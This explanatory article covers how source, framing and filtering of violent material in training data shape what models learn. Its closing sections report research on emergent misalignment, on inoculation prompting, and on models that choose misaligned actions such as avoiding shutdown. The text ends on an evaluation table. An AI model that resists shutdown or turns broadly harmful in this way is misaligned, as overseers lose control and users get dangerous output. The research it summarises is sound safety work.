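# Curating violent material in AI training data: how source and framing shape what a model learns

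## What a model learns from violent text and images

Developers train large AI models on text and images gathered mostly from the web, some of which show or describe people being hurt. Data curation means deciding which material a model trains on, and in what form. This is hard with violent material because the same injury can appear in a surgeon's case report, on a news site, in a war museum's collection, or on a shock site (a website or forum that shows real death and injury for entertainment or provocation). Removing every depiction of the injury would also remove the medical and historical material, but a developer who keeps them all also trains the model on the shock site's jokes.

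The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, divides development into stages, including pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict or generate a vast body of data. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The problem of violent material arises chiefly in pretraining, because that is when bulk web material enters.

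### How words and captions become associations

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a document. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example "The food was", after which the model assigns a probability to "delicious", "expensive", "bland" and every other word in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the penalty is larger when that probability is lower. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this penalty over an enormous number of examples.

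Averaged over the whole corpus, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. If "delicious" comes next in 30 documents out of 100, the best prediction gives it 30%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as an approximation of the distribution of its training text. It is only an approximation, and the model must also handle sentences that appear in no document. But the penalty is calculated the same way for a diagnosis as for a joke about the patient. If mocking remarks follow a certain share of the descriptions of injury in the corpus, a well-trained model will give such remarks roughly that probability after a similar description.

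Image models get their associations from captions, the text paired with each training image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes a standard example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP turns each image and each caption in a batch into a vector, a list of numbers. Training moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but they found this inefficient and noted that the text people put beside pictures varies widely. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from similar pairs, but they produce a picture from the text.

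Few of these captions are like the ones printed under newspaper photographs. *LAION-5B* (2022), a very large public dataset of image–text pairs, took its text from the alternative text in web pages' code, which screen readers can read aloud in place of a picture. It then discarded English pairs whose image and text vectors had a similarity below 0.28. That check measures whether the words fit the picture, so a cruel joke that names an injury may score as well as a diagnosis.

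Some newer developers replace web captions with machine-written ones. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes recaptioning images from two web collections because their alternative text is often noisy, while keeping some original captions that matched their pictures well. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) kept an original caption if its match score was above 0.65, had a captioning model improve it if the score was between 0.30 and 0.65, and replaced it if the score was lower. The goal in both cases was better pictures. For violent images, the likely side effect is that a caption written from the pixels alone leaves out both a shock site's mockery and a surgeon's diagnosis.

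The best measurement of how closely a model's associations follow its data concerns gender, not violence. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of almost 200 million human figures in a smaller LAION dataset. For each of some 2,000 words, mostly social roles and occupations, they counted how often the word appeared beside pictures of only women and of only men. They then measured how strongly trained models associated the same word with women or men. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They compared existing models and did not retrain one on altered data, so this is a correlation, though a strong one. It leaves about a third of the variation to indirect associations and the training process.

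Girrbach and colleagues also collected every image in the same dataset whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. People they had labelled as Middle Eastern appeared among these images about three times as often as their share of the whole dataset would predict, and people labelled as Black about one and a half times as often. The results on race were inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether the models inherited this skew. The word search also doesn't separate suspects from victims, because captions about a murder suspect and a murder victim both contain "murder".

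### One photograph in four places

To illustrate that limit, suppose four publishers use the same photograph of a shrapnel wound in a baker's forearm, taken after the shelling of a market.

| Provenance | Words beside the photograph | Framing | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical journal | Fragment injury to the forearm, before cleaning and closure | Diagnosis | Describes |
| News report | A baker hurt in the shelling, which the mayor's office calls a crime | Report | Describes, and passes on a condemnation |
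| War archive | Civilian casualty; date, place and photographer recorded | Report | Describes |
| Shock site | A joke about the arm, with laughing replies | Mockery | Promotes |

Provenance is where an item came from (the site, publication, archive or forum) and what is recorded about it. Framing is how the surrounding words or images present the violence, whether as report, diagnosis, warning, mockery or praise. Stance is whether the item describes, condemns or promotes the violence it contains. All four rows have the same topic, so a filter that removes items by subject alone would treat them alike even if it worked perfectly.

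Provenance predicts framing fairly well in this table, which makes it useful, but the prediction can fail. Readers may post jokes under the news report. A paramedic may soberly explain on the shock site how to stop the bleeding. The archive may hold a propaganda poster that uses the photograph to celebrate the attack, with a curator's note on who printed it and why. That page contains both praise and description of the violence, so anyone judging the item has to decide how much of the page to include.

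### The mixture, worked through

Suppose a developer wants to know how often mockery follows the word "wound" across the whole training text. For each source, take the share of all the occurrences of "wound" that come from that source. Multiply it by how often mockery follows the word in that source. Then add up the results. In symbols, with w for the word, y for the kind of continuation and s for the source:

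P(y | w) = Σₛ P(s | w) · P(y | w, s)

This is a standard probability identity, so it holds for any corpus. It is relevant to models because the best next-word predictor reproduces the corpus's proportions. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 occurrences of "wound".

| Source | Occurrences | Followed by mockery | Left by a word filter | Of these, followed by mockery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
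| Medical | 6,000 (60%) | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| News | 3,000 (30%) | 30 (rate 0.01) | 1,500 | 15 |
| Shock site | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (rate 0.5) | 800 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 530 (5.3%) | 3,500 | 415 (11.9%) |

Before any filtering, mockery follows 5.3% of occurrences, and almost all of it comes from a shock site that supplies a tenth of the text. If the developer removes only that site, mockery follows 30 of the remaining 9,000 occurrences, or 0.33%.

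The last two columns show what might happen if a word filter removed any passage with too many terms from a list of injury words. Surgeons need such terms to write a case report more than people need them to make jokes, so in the example the filter removes 80% of the medical text, 50% of the news and only 20% of the shock-site text. The number of mocking passages falls from 530 to 415, but their share more than doubles, to about 11.9%, because the filter removes two thirds of everything else.

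These numbers were chosen to produce that result, and a filter that caught mostly shock-site text would lower the share of mockery. The share rises whenever a filter removes a smaller fraction of mocking passages than of other passages. A developer can check whether a real filter does this by counting what it removes from each source.

### Whether a model keeps the sources apart

One good objection to this arithmetic is that a model rarely processes "wound" on its own. The word comes in a sentence, often a page, and the surrounding text indicates the source. If the text so far reads "The surgeon reviewed the wound on day three and", there might be a 99% chance that the source is medical, 0.9% that it is news and 0.1% that it is a shock site (again, invented figures). With the same rates of mockery as before, the overall chance of mockery is about 0.06%. The shock-site text in the corpus therefore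 has almost no effect on how the model continues this sentence.

Models pick up cues of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that, after seeing enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry, can recognise and produce new poems in that style. Such a model can presumably also tell a surgical journal from a forum. Developers can also supply the cue directly. The *Nucleus-Image* team put a short description of the kind of data before each training example, a method similar to what language-model researchers call metadata conditioning.

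Relying on this separation would be risky, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats how often things occur together in the training text as a prior, a starting expectation that the model applies to any prompt. When the prompt favours one answer and the prior favours another, the model can still produce the more frequent pairing. That analysis concerns factual errors, but if it also applies to tone, a strong association between injury and mockery could affect output even in contexts where mockery is inappropriate. Short prompts are also a problem, because a request of three or four words to an image generator may give almost no indication of a source, in which case the output will be close to the average across all sources.

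The mixture formula gives the association to expect when context is thin, but experiments are needed to find how far richer context protects the model. On a shock site, the web address, slang and jokes appear together, so a model could be responding to any of them. To separate the effect of the source from the effect of the framing, a tester has to change the stated source and the wording one at a time.

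### Thresholds, precision and recall

Developers cannot read a web-scale corpus, so they use software to select training data. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) break every selection method into two parts: a function that scores each item and a rule that turns the score into a decision. A blocklist gives the crudest score, yes or no, and removes any item that contains a listed word or web address. A classifier is a model that scores items for membership of a category, such as graphic violence, and the developer flags items that score above a chosen threshold.

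A filter's precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and its recall is the share of truly harmful items that it flags. If the mocking passages count as the harmful ones, the invented word filter above scores badly on both. It removed 6,500 passages, of which 115 were mocking, so its precision was about 1.8%. There were 530 mocking passages in total, so its recall was about 22%. Raising a classifier's threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Precision is easier to measure, because reviewers only have to check what the filter flagged, while measuring recall requires searching everything it let through.

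*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a general safety classifier had predicted to be severe. The audit confirmed only 2.7% of them, which is very low precision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists high precision and high recall among the things pretraining curation still needs, and describes experiments in the area as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

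*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most language-model pretraining relies on simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular web addresses or explicit profanity. Filtering by a list of addresses or swear words doesn't account for a text's stance toward the violence it describes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates, not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data, and leaving detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

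A thorough process for curating violent material starts with choosing sources and recording where each item came from. The curator then judges how the surrounding words present the violence, and sorts text and images by that framing as well as by subject. The developer can remove flagged items, keep them with a label, or rewrite them, and may give some of the remaining items more weight in training to offset what the filters removed. Finally, the developer tests the trained model, because a count of what went into the corpus can't show how well the model distinguishes between its sources.

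## Choosing sources and recording where material came from

A curator first decides which sites and collections to include in the corpus. This takes little work, because one decision about a site covers every page on it. It was also very effective in the invented corpus above, where leaving out one shock site removed almost all the mockery.

A bad choice of sources is hard to correct later. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, less toxic by training it further on documents that a classifier had scored as non-toxic. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, which is not the same as violent. They gave the model non-toxic first halves of sentences and generated 25 continuations of each. The share of these prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48%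 before the extra training to 23% after it.

### Deciding what to admit

To decide whether to include a source, a curator needs to know how much violent material it would add and how often that material mocks or praises the violence. Software can count the passages, but people have to read them to judge their tone, and they can read only a sample. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen passages about injuries from a large newspaper's site and find none that mock or praise the violence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. This estimate comes from a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. If the newspaper would add a million such passages, up to about 10,000 of them could mock or praise the violence. That is more than the 5,000 that a small shock site would add if half of its 10,000 passages were jokes.

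If a newspaper's site contains jokes about violence, they are probably in the readers' comments, so the curator can sample the comment pages separately and admit the articles without them. It is often more useful to choose sections of a site than whole sites, because rejecting the whole site would lose the articles and accepting it would let in the jokes.

### Address blocklists and what they miss

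Developers usually enforce these rulings with software that checks the host name in each page's address (the part that identifies the site) against a blocklist. This method works on billions of pages because nobody has to open them, but the address is the only evidence it uses.

A domain blocklist misses a shock site that moves to a new domain until somebody notices. It also misses copies, such as a clip and the joke posted with it that a user reposts on a social platform no developer would want to block outright. Subreddits all share Reddit's host name, so a developer who wants to exclude a forum about death but keep one for nurses has to match the rest of the address as well. The blocklist also discards every sober page on a listed site, including a paramedic's advice on how to stop bleeding.

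To build GPT-2's training corpus, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and filtered them with a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. Gehman and colleagues compared the result with OpenWebText, an open replica of about the same size, roughly 8 million documents. Their classifier scored 4.3% of OpenAI's documents as toxic, against 2.1% of the replica's. A corpus filtered with such a blocklist can therefore still contain about twice the share of toxic documents found in a similar corpus. The comparison can't show that the blocklist had no effect, because the two collections cover different though overlapping periods and nobody knows how toxic OpenAI's would have been without the blocklist.

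### Tracing text back to banned forums

Gehman and colleagues could learn more about the replica because its makers had kept the web address of every document. They matched those addresses against public records of Reddit posts and published ratings of news sites' factual reliability. At least 212,000 documents, about 3% of the replica, came from links on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (put behind restricted access). These documents were markedly more toxic than the rest. Less reliable news sites also tended to have a larger share of toxic documents, though the rank correlation was moderate (−0.35).

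OpenAI's corpus came without web addresses, so the researchers could trace only the documents that also appeared in the replica, at least 2.3 million of them. Of these, at least 63,000 had been shared on banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 on The_Donald and 4,000 on WhiteRights. Among the overlapping documents whose news site had a rating, at least 12%, or 272,000, came from sites of low or mixed reliability. These figures are all lower bounds for one corpus from 2019 and don't indicate what developers include in training data now.

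The documents were pages elsewhere on the web that forum members had linked to, and some of the hosts may have been respectable. A host blocklist lets a newspaper article through no matter who shared it, which is the right result for that one article because its words are the same either way. But a hostile forum whose members share only reports of crimes by one group can fill a corpus with accurate articles in badly skewed proportions. A curator can detect this only by knowing how each page was found as well as where it was published.

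### What to record for each item

Gehman and colleagues recommended that anyone who builds a training corpus publish the original text, source addresses, timestamps and any platform-specific metadata. A somewhat longer record is worth keeping for violent material. The table shows this record for the news report's copy of the baker's photograph.

| Record | Entry for the photograph | Use |
|---|---|---|
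| Full address | The article's own page, beyond the newspaper's host name | Checking the item against a blocklist drawn up later |
| Section of the site | Foreign news | Separating articles from readers' comments |
| Publisher | The newspaper, and the agency that supplied the picture | Telling an original from a copy |
| Dates | Publication and collection | Spotting a domain that changed hands in between |
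| Caption | The printed words, unedited | Judging the framing |
| Route | A link from the front page, or from a forum | Finding skewed selection |

The original caption matters most when a developer plans to replace it with a machine-written one, as the *Nucleus-Image* team did with poorly matched captions. The curator should store it even if the model never trains on it.

Collection dates matter because judgments about sites change. Reddit may ban a forum years after a crawler has followed its links. A developer who has recorded full addresses and collection dates can apply a current blocklist to an older corpus. Without those records, the developer may be unable to trace most of the material. Researchers who examined GPT-2's data could trace less than a third of it.

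### Norman, the captioner trained on a forum about death

Norman is a much-publicised demonstration that source matters. Researchers at MIT built it in 2018 to write captions for images. According to the project's page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, they trained it on captions from a subreddit devoted to documenting death, then compared its descriptions of Rorschach inkblots with those of a standard captioner trained on MSCOCO, a general image dataset. Kessler (2018), in *MIT Scientists Create 'Psychopath' AI Named Norman*, reports that the standard model captioned one blot "a black and white photo of a small bird", while Norman captioned it "man gets pulled into dough machine".

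Accounts differ on what the researchers used to train Norman. Kessler reported that they exposed it to a stream of images of gruesome deaths. The makers, who are the better authority on their own experiment, said they took only the captions, matched them with randomly generated inkblots, and used no image of a real person dying. Their note is reproduced in the Association of American Universities' *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI*. Digital Trends' *MIT Trained an A.I. With Reddit, and it Became a Psychopath* (2018) also reported that they used only captions.

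This detail changes what we can conclude from Norman. If the researchers paired captions with random blots during training, the model had no link between blot and caption to learn, and could learn only what the forum's captions were like in general. Its answers would then be samples of the forum's writing, with little or no interpretation of the picture. Norman would still show that a model whose training captions all describe deaths will describe deaths, even when the picture shows nothing of the kind.

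The Norman experiment can't show that the forum's framing made a difference, because the researchers compared Norman only with a general-purpose model. They would have needed another captioner trained on news captions about killings or on captions from forensic medicine. The published examples suggest that topic was the cause. "Man is shot dead in front of his screaming wife" is a flat description with no joke in it, and a newspaper could print it. Someone who favoured filtering by subject alone could therefore cite Norman in support. The project pages also give only selected examples, with no count of how often the model produced something violent, and they report no test of a mixed corpus, which is what developers use.

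### Putting the address in front of the document

Researchers have tried metadata conditioning, introduced above, on mixed web text. The method of Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, has four steps:

1. Take the host name from each document's address, so that every article in the English Wikipedia gets the same label.
2. Put that label on a line before the document.
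3. Train the model to predict the document's words, with no penalty for failing to predict the label.
4. For the final 10% of training, leave the labels out, so that the model also works without one.

For a document with words x₁, x₂ and so on, and a label c, the penalty during the first 90% of training is

−Σₜ log P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and in the final 10% the c disappears. In terms of the mixture formula in the previous section, the label gives the model s. It can learn how often mockery follows "wound" in each source separately, without first having to guess which source it is reading.

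Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to make training more efficient, and they tested models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with their method on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words), averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model of the same size scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The unlabelled final phase was essential. When they labelled every document to the end of training and then used the model without a label, the average fell to 50.3%. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

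A user can also steer the finished model by typing a web address before the prompt, which is the more interesting result for violent material. The researchers generated 4,096 passages from each model with no prompt, then another 4,096 with Wikipedia's address as the prompt, and scored them all with a toxicity classifier. The address lowered average toxicity in an ordinary model and lowered it further in a conditioned one. They also tried the address of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive content, on a set of common-sense questions. Accuracy was 53.6%, against 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. That test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how hostile the model becomes with 4chan's address. But a shock site's address could presumably make output crueller, since Wikipedia's made it less toxic. The unlabelled final phase of training does not remove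 users' ability to steer the model this way.

Tests of an older model, CTRL, give reason to doubt that a source label reliably controls what a model writes. CTRL's developers trained it with codes for the source of each document. Gehman and colleagues found that with the Wikipedia code and no prompt, CTRL was much less toxic than the other models they tested. Most of that benefit disappeared when the code was followed by half a sentence of non-toxic web text, about a dozen words. In that test, 44% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 50% under CTRL's code for general web links. A developer who hopes that a medical label will keep a model's writing clinical should therefore test it with prompts that encourage non-clinical writing.

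#### Why the label works

Gao and colleagues then replaced each site's address with a fixed random string. This removed any clues in the name, such as "medical" or "news", but the average score stayed at 56.7%. Shortening the address to its ending, such as "org", lowered the score to 56.2%. The researchers concluded that labels work mainly by grouping documents that belong together, though they could not explain how this happens inside the model.

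If that is right, a curator needs labels that are consistent and divide the material in the right places, but the labels don't have to be descriptive. A label for a whole newspaper groups its war reporting with the jokes underneath it. Using full addresses instead of host names barely changed the score, at 56.8%, but the ten tests measured knowledge and reasoning. A finer division might matter more for tone. Similarly, the random-string test showed equal accuracy, but the researchers did not report whether random labels steer toxicity as well as real ones do.

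Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found more mixed results. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, labelling pages with their full web address, a score for educational quality, or their topic and format. Only the address sped up training, whereas Gao and colleagues had found machine-written topic labels about as good as addresses. The benefit of addresses appeared when the test prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7% for an ordinary model) and almost vanished when it included none (46.9% against 46.7%). Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' recipe and failed to reproduce its gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

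Those labels were good for steering, however. Fan and colleagues ran the model twice at each word, once with the label and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The scores here are the model's raw estimates of how likely each possible next word is. When γ is 0, the label has no effect; at 1 it applies normally, and higher values amplify it. With γ at 1.5 and a label for health articles, GPT-4o, another language model, rated continuations of medical prompts 9.1 out of 10, up from 8.0.

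Amplifying a label changes a model's style more reliably than it improves accuracy. Given the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical achievements that included the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto. With a fashion-blog label and γ at 4, it said that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because he wore too much jewellery. A surgical label might produce a description of a wound in the right tone but with the wrong anatomy. Neither team tested violent text, so applying their results to shock sites and case reports is an extrapolation. The results do support recording source and format separately, since the two kinds of label had different effects.

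### Why a reputable source is not neutral

Gehman and colleagues' results suggest that a curator can't simply sort sources into good and bad and admit the good ones. GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on books and not on Reddit links, yet it produced toxic text sooner than the models trained on web pages. The researchers attribute this to the amount of toxic language in the books. Novels contain insults and cruelty because their characters insult and mistreat each other, so a curator can't assume that books are a safe category.

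Accurate news has a subtler problem with the groups of people it mentions. Suppose a careful newspaper names a small religious minority mainly when religion is relevant to a story, but names the majority faith in coverage of weddings, holidays, schools and much else.

| Group | Articles that name it | Of these, reports of attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Majority | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |

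A newspaper can report twice as many attacks in connection with a majority group as with a minority, yet mention violence in a ten times larger share of its references to the minority. A model trained on this text learns from those shares rather than the totals. Every article may be true and condemn the attack it reports, so a filter for mockery or praise would remove none of them.

Filtering with a classifier can make the imbalance worse. Gehman and colleagues point to research showing that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Suppose a detector with this fault removes 300 of the 700 peaceful articles about the minority and keeps all the attack reports. The share of violent articles then rises from 30% to about 43%, which strengthens the association between the group and violence.

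This arithmetic would lead one to expect the kind of skew that Girrbach and colleagues found in web captions with crime-related words. Their finding comes from general web data, so it can't show how much a newspaper's choices contribute. Before admitting each reputable source, a curator can still calculate what fraction of the articles that name a group concern violence. If the fraction is disproportionately high, the curator can add sources in which members of the group appear as neighbours, shopkeepers or footballers. This changes the proportion without removing accurate reports, which the model needs to learn about real events.

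### What EU rules require developers to disclose

Outsiders can examine a company's choice of sources only if the company publishes them. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

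A provider that scrapes the web itself must name its crawlers, describe their purpose and behaviour, say when they collected data, and describe the types of site they visited, such as news sites, forums or the websites of cultural heritage institutions. It must also list the top 10% of all domain names by the size of the content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

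The list has large gaps for anyone looking for shock sites. It requires entries only at the level of "example.com", so Reddit would appear as a single name, and readers couldn't tell whether the provider took the forum about death or the one for nurses. Ranking by size also favours big sites over small ones. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, the top 2% of addresses supplied 65% of the documents. If a provider's scraped data were similarly lopsided, a list of the top tenth could cover most of the text but leave nine in ten sites unnamed, quite possibly including every small shock site.

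Ready-made public datasets fall under a different part of the template. There the provider names and links to each large dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. The European Commission includes snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in this category. A provider that takes its web text from Common Crawl can therefore name the archive without listing any of the domains in it. Providers also do not have to disclose the exact mix of their sources, which is necessary for using the mixture formula.

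In the template, providers also give a general description of any measures against illegal content, such as blocklists, keywords or classifiers, but they needn't give details. The template includes terrorist material as an example of illegal content. This part doesn't cover lawful violent material, which includes most news photographs of violence.

Few companies had filled in the form before enforcement began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, all from smaller developers or research projects, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models, which scored 92.9% for transparency. They also scored a similarly structured document that Microsoft had posted alongside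 its Phi-4 model but had not labelled as the required summary, and gave its section on scraped data a zero.

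## Judging how the surrounding text presents violence

Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the shock site that posted the photograph of the baker's arm. The reporter quotes five of the jokes in full and then condemns them. A curator who judges articles by their stance would keep this one, which would add the jokes to the corpus and train the model to predict them.

Researchers have studied whether adding a warning or condemnation to a text changes what a model learns from it, but mostly with insecure computer code, reckless advice and text about AI. The closest material to violence they have used is a set of abusive replies from Reddit.

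Harmful content is easier to separate from its framing in code than in most violent text, because a security hole works whether the programmer praises it or deplores it. Instructions for injuring someone also work regardless of framing. In a joke about a wound, however, the mockery is the harmful part, and removing it leaves only a description of the wound. Results from code should therefore apply best to instructions, and to jokes or praise that a document quotes in full. They are a poorer guide to plain descriptions of injury.

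### Insecure code wrapped in warnings

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on several versions of material about insecure code. One version presented the code as if it were correct. Another surrounded it with warnings like "DO NOT USE". A third described the flaws in prose without showing any code, and a fourth mentioned them in passing, for example in fiction about hacking. Enkhbayar mixed each version with clean code, then asked the models to write ordinary functions, such as database queries, where a careless programmer might leave a security flaw.

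| Training material | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, shown plainly | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code, wrapped in warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose description, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mention | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings made little difference to how often the model wrote insecure code, but leaving the code out made a large difference. Enkhbayar concludes that developers should treat all training content as a potential positive example, whatever its framing.

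That is a strong conclusion for what was probably a small experiment. Every rate in the middle column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, though this is only a guess because the 12% in the last column doesn't fit that count. If so, 25 of 30 outputs were insecure after plain exposure and 23 of 30 after warned exposure. Enkhbayar reports that the difference is not statistically significant, but with so few outputs, the data would be compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction in the insecure rate to a 14-point increase. The rise from 16.7% to 33.3% after prose descriptions would amount to five more outputs, and chance alone would produce a gap that large almost a quarter of the time.

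The last column shows that the model did learn the framing. It learned to write the warnings itself. For a request r, the chance of insecure code c can be split according to whether the output also contains a warning f:

P(c | r) = P(f | r) · P(c | r, f) + P(no f | r) · P(c | r, no f)

After training on warned code, P(f | r) was about 1, so the second half of the sum is about zero. The 76.7% is the rate of insecure code in outputs that carry a warning, and the experiment doesn't show what the model would do without one. If the 100% covers all outputs, as Enkhbayar's definition implies, the model also put "do not use" on the quarter or so of its outputs that contained no insecure code, so it had learned to attach warnings to code but not to tell which code needed them.

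Language models are known to handle negation poorly, which may be part of the explanation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases when the question was negated, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. However, that test concerned prompts rather than training data, and further training with a purpose-built objective reduced the failures.

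Enkhbayar also examined features in a second model, Gemma-2-2B. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany one kind of text. A feature linked to code execution was about equally active when the model wrote insecure code with and without a warning, and far less active when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar takes this to mean that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. But the model was writing flawed code with or without the warning, so a feature that tracks code ought to respond similarly. Comparing flawed code with a prose explanation of the flaw would be a better test.

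### When a teaching request kept the harm from spreading

Researchers have also studied whether bad training examples worsen a model's behaviour in other areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming. For instance, they praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers intended.

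They also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the broad misbehaviour did not appear in that case. The answers still contained insecure code, so a few words about why the user wanted it had changed how far the misbehaviour spread.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this effect into a technique. Before fine-tuning, they began each training example with an instruction asking for the trait they didn't want the model to learn. They removed the instruction when they used the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals.

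They did the same with insecure code, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and emergent misalignment almost disappeared. An instruction that mentioned a subtle error in the code also worked, but a very similar one without that mention did not, which suggests that the framing has to describe the bad behaviour.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. If the model gives the next word a 1% chance, the training penalty (the negative natural logarithm of that chance) is about 4.6. If an instruction has already raised the chance to 50%, the penalty is about 0.7, which leaves much less for training to correct. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming more malicious in general, but this reduces it less when the instruction has already made malicious text likely in that one setting.

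A condemnation rejects the harmful behaviour that an inoculating instruction requests, but a specific condemnation can also prepare the model for what follows. If the newspaper introduces the jokes by saying that the site's users were trying to humiliate an injured man, cruelty becomes more likely in the next few lines. A banner warning that some readers may be upset indicates much less about what is coming. Tan and colleagues' explanation suggests that the newspaper's introduction would give more protection than the banner, though they tested neither.

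The order of the text should matter too, because a model that predicts text from left to right uses only the earlier words. A rebuke that comes after the jokes cannot help the model predict them, though it can teach the model that a rebuke tends to follow such jokes, which may be useful in itself.

### Abusive replies from Reddit

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique on hostile language. They took replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and kept those that were persuasive and toxic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 pairs of posts and replies, adding an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".

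Four of the five instructions tested lowered the harassment score of the finished model's replies, compared with a model trained on the unaltered data and told to be respectful only at test time. More strongly worded instructions worked better. One that asked for a response that would trigger a moderation system did not work, and irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", had less effect than the successful ones. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the model that judged them gave politer arguments higher ratings.

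Mockery of the injured is much closer to these abusive replies than to a security hole, because in both cases the harm lies in how the writer treats a person. The finding about these replies is therefore the best evidence that framing could matter for a shock site's jokes. However, it comes from fine-tuning on a collection in which every example was abusive, which is very different from a pretraining corpus. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

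The exact wording can matter a great deal. In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's answer were right. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Newspapers and archives don't write their introductions for models, so a curator can't count on their wording to have the desired effect.

### Teaching a framing through documents

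In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the framing specifically for the experiment. Pretraining documents already have their own framing, which the model learns to predict along with the rest of the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier stage in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in what it contained about AI. Two of the models received extra machine-written documents, about 1% of their data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

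The researchers then gave each model a choice between two actions in situations where bad behaviour would help an AI, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. They had based the extra documents on questions drawn from articles, and held back a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effect generalised.

| Training data about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
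|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed by a blocklist | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

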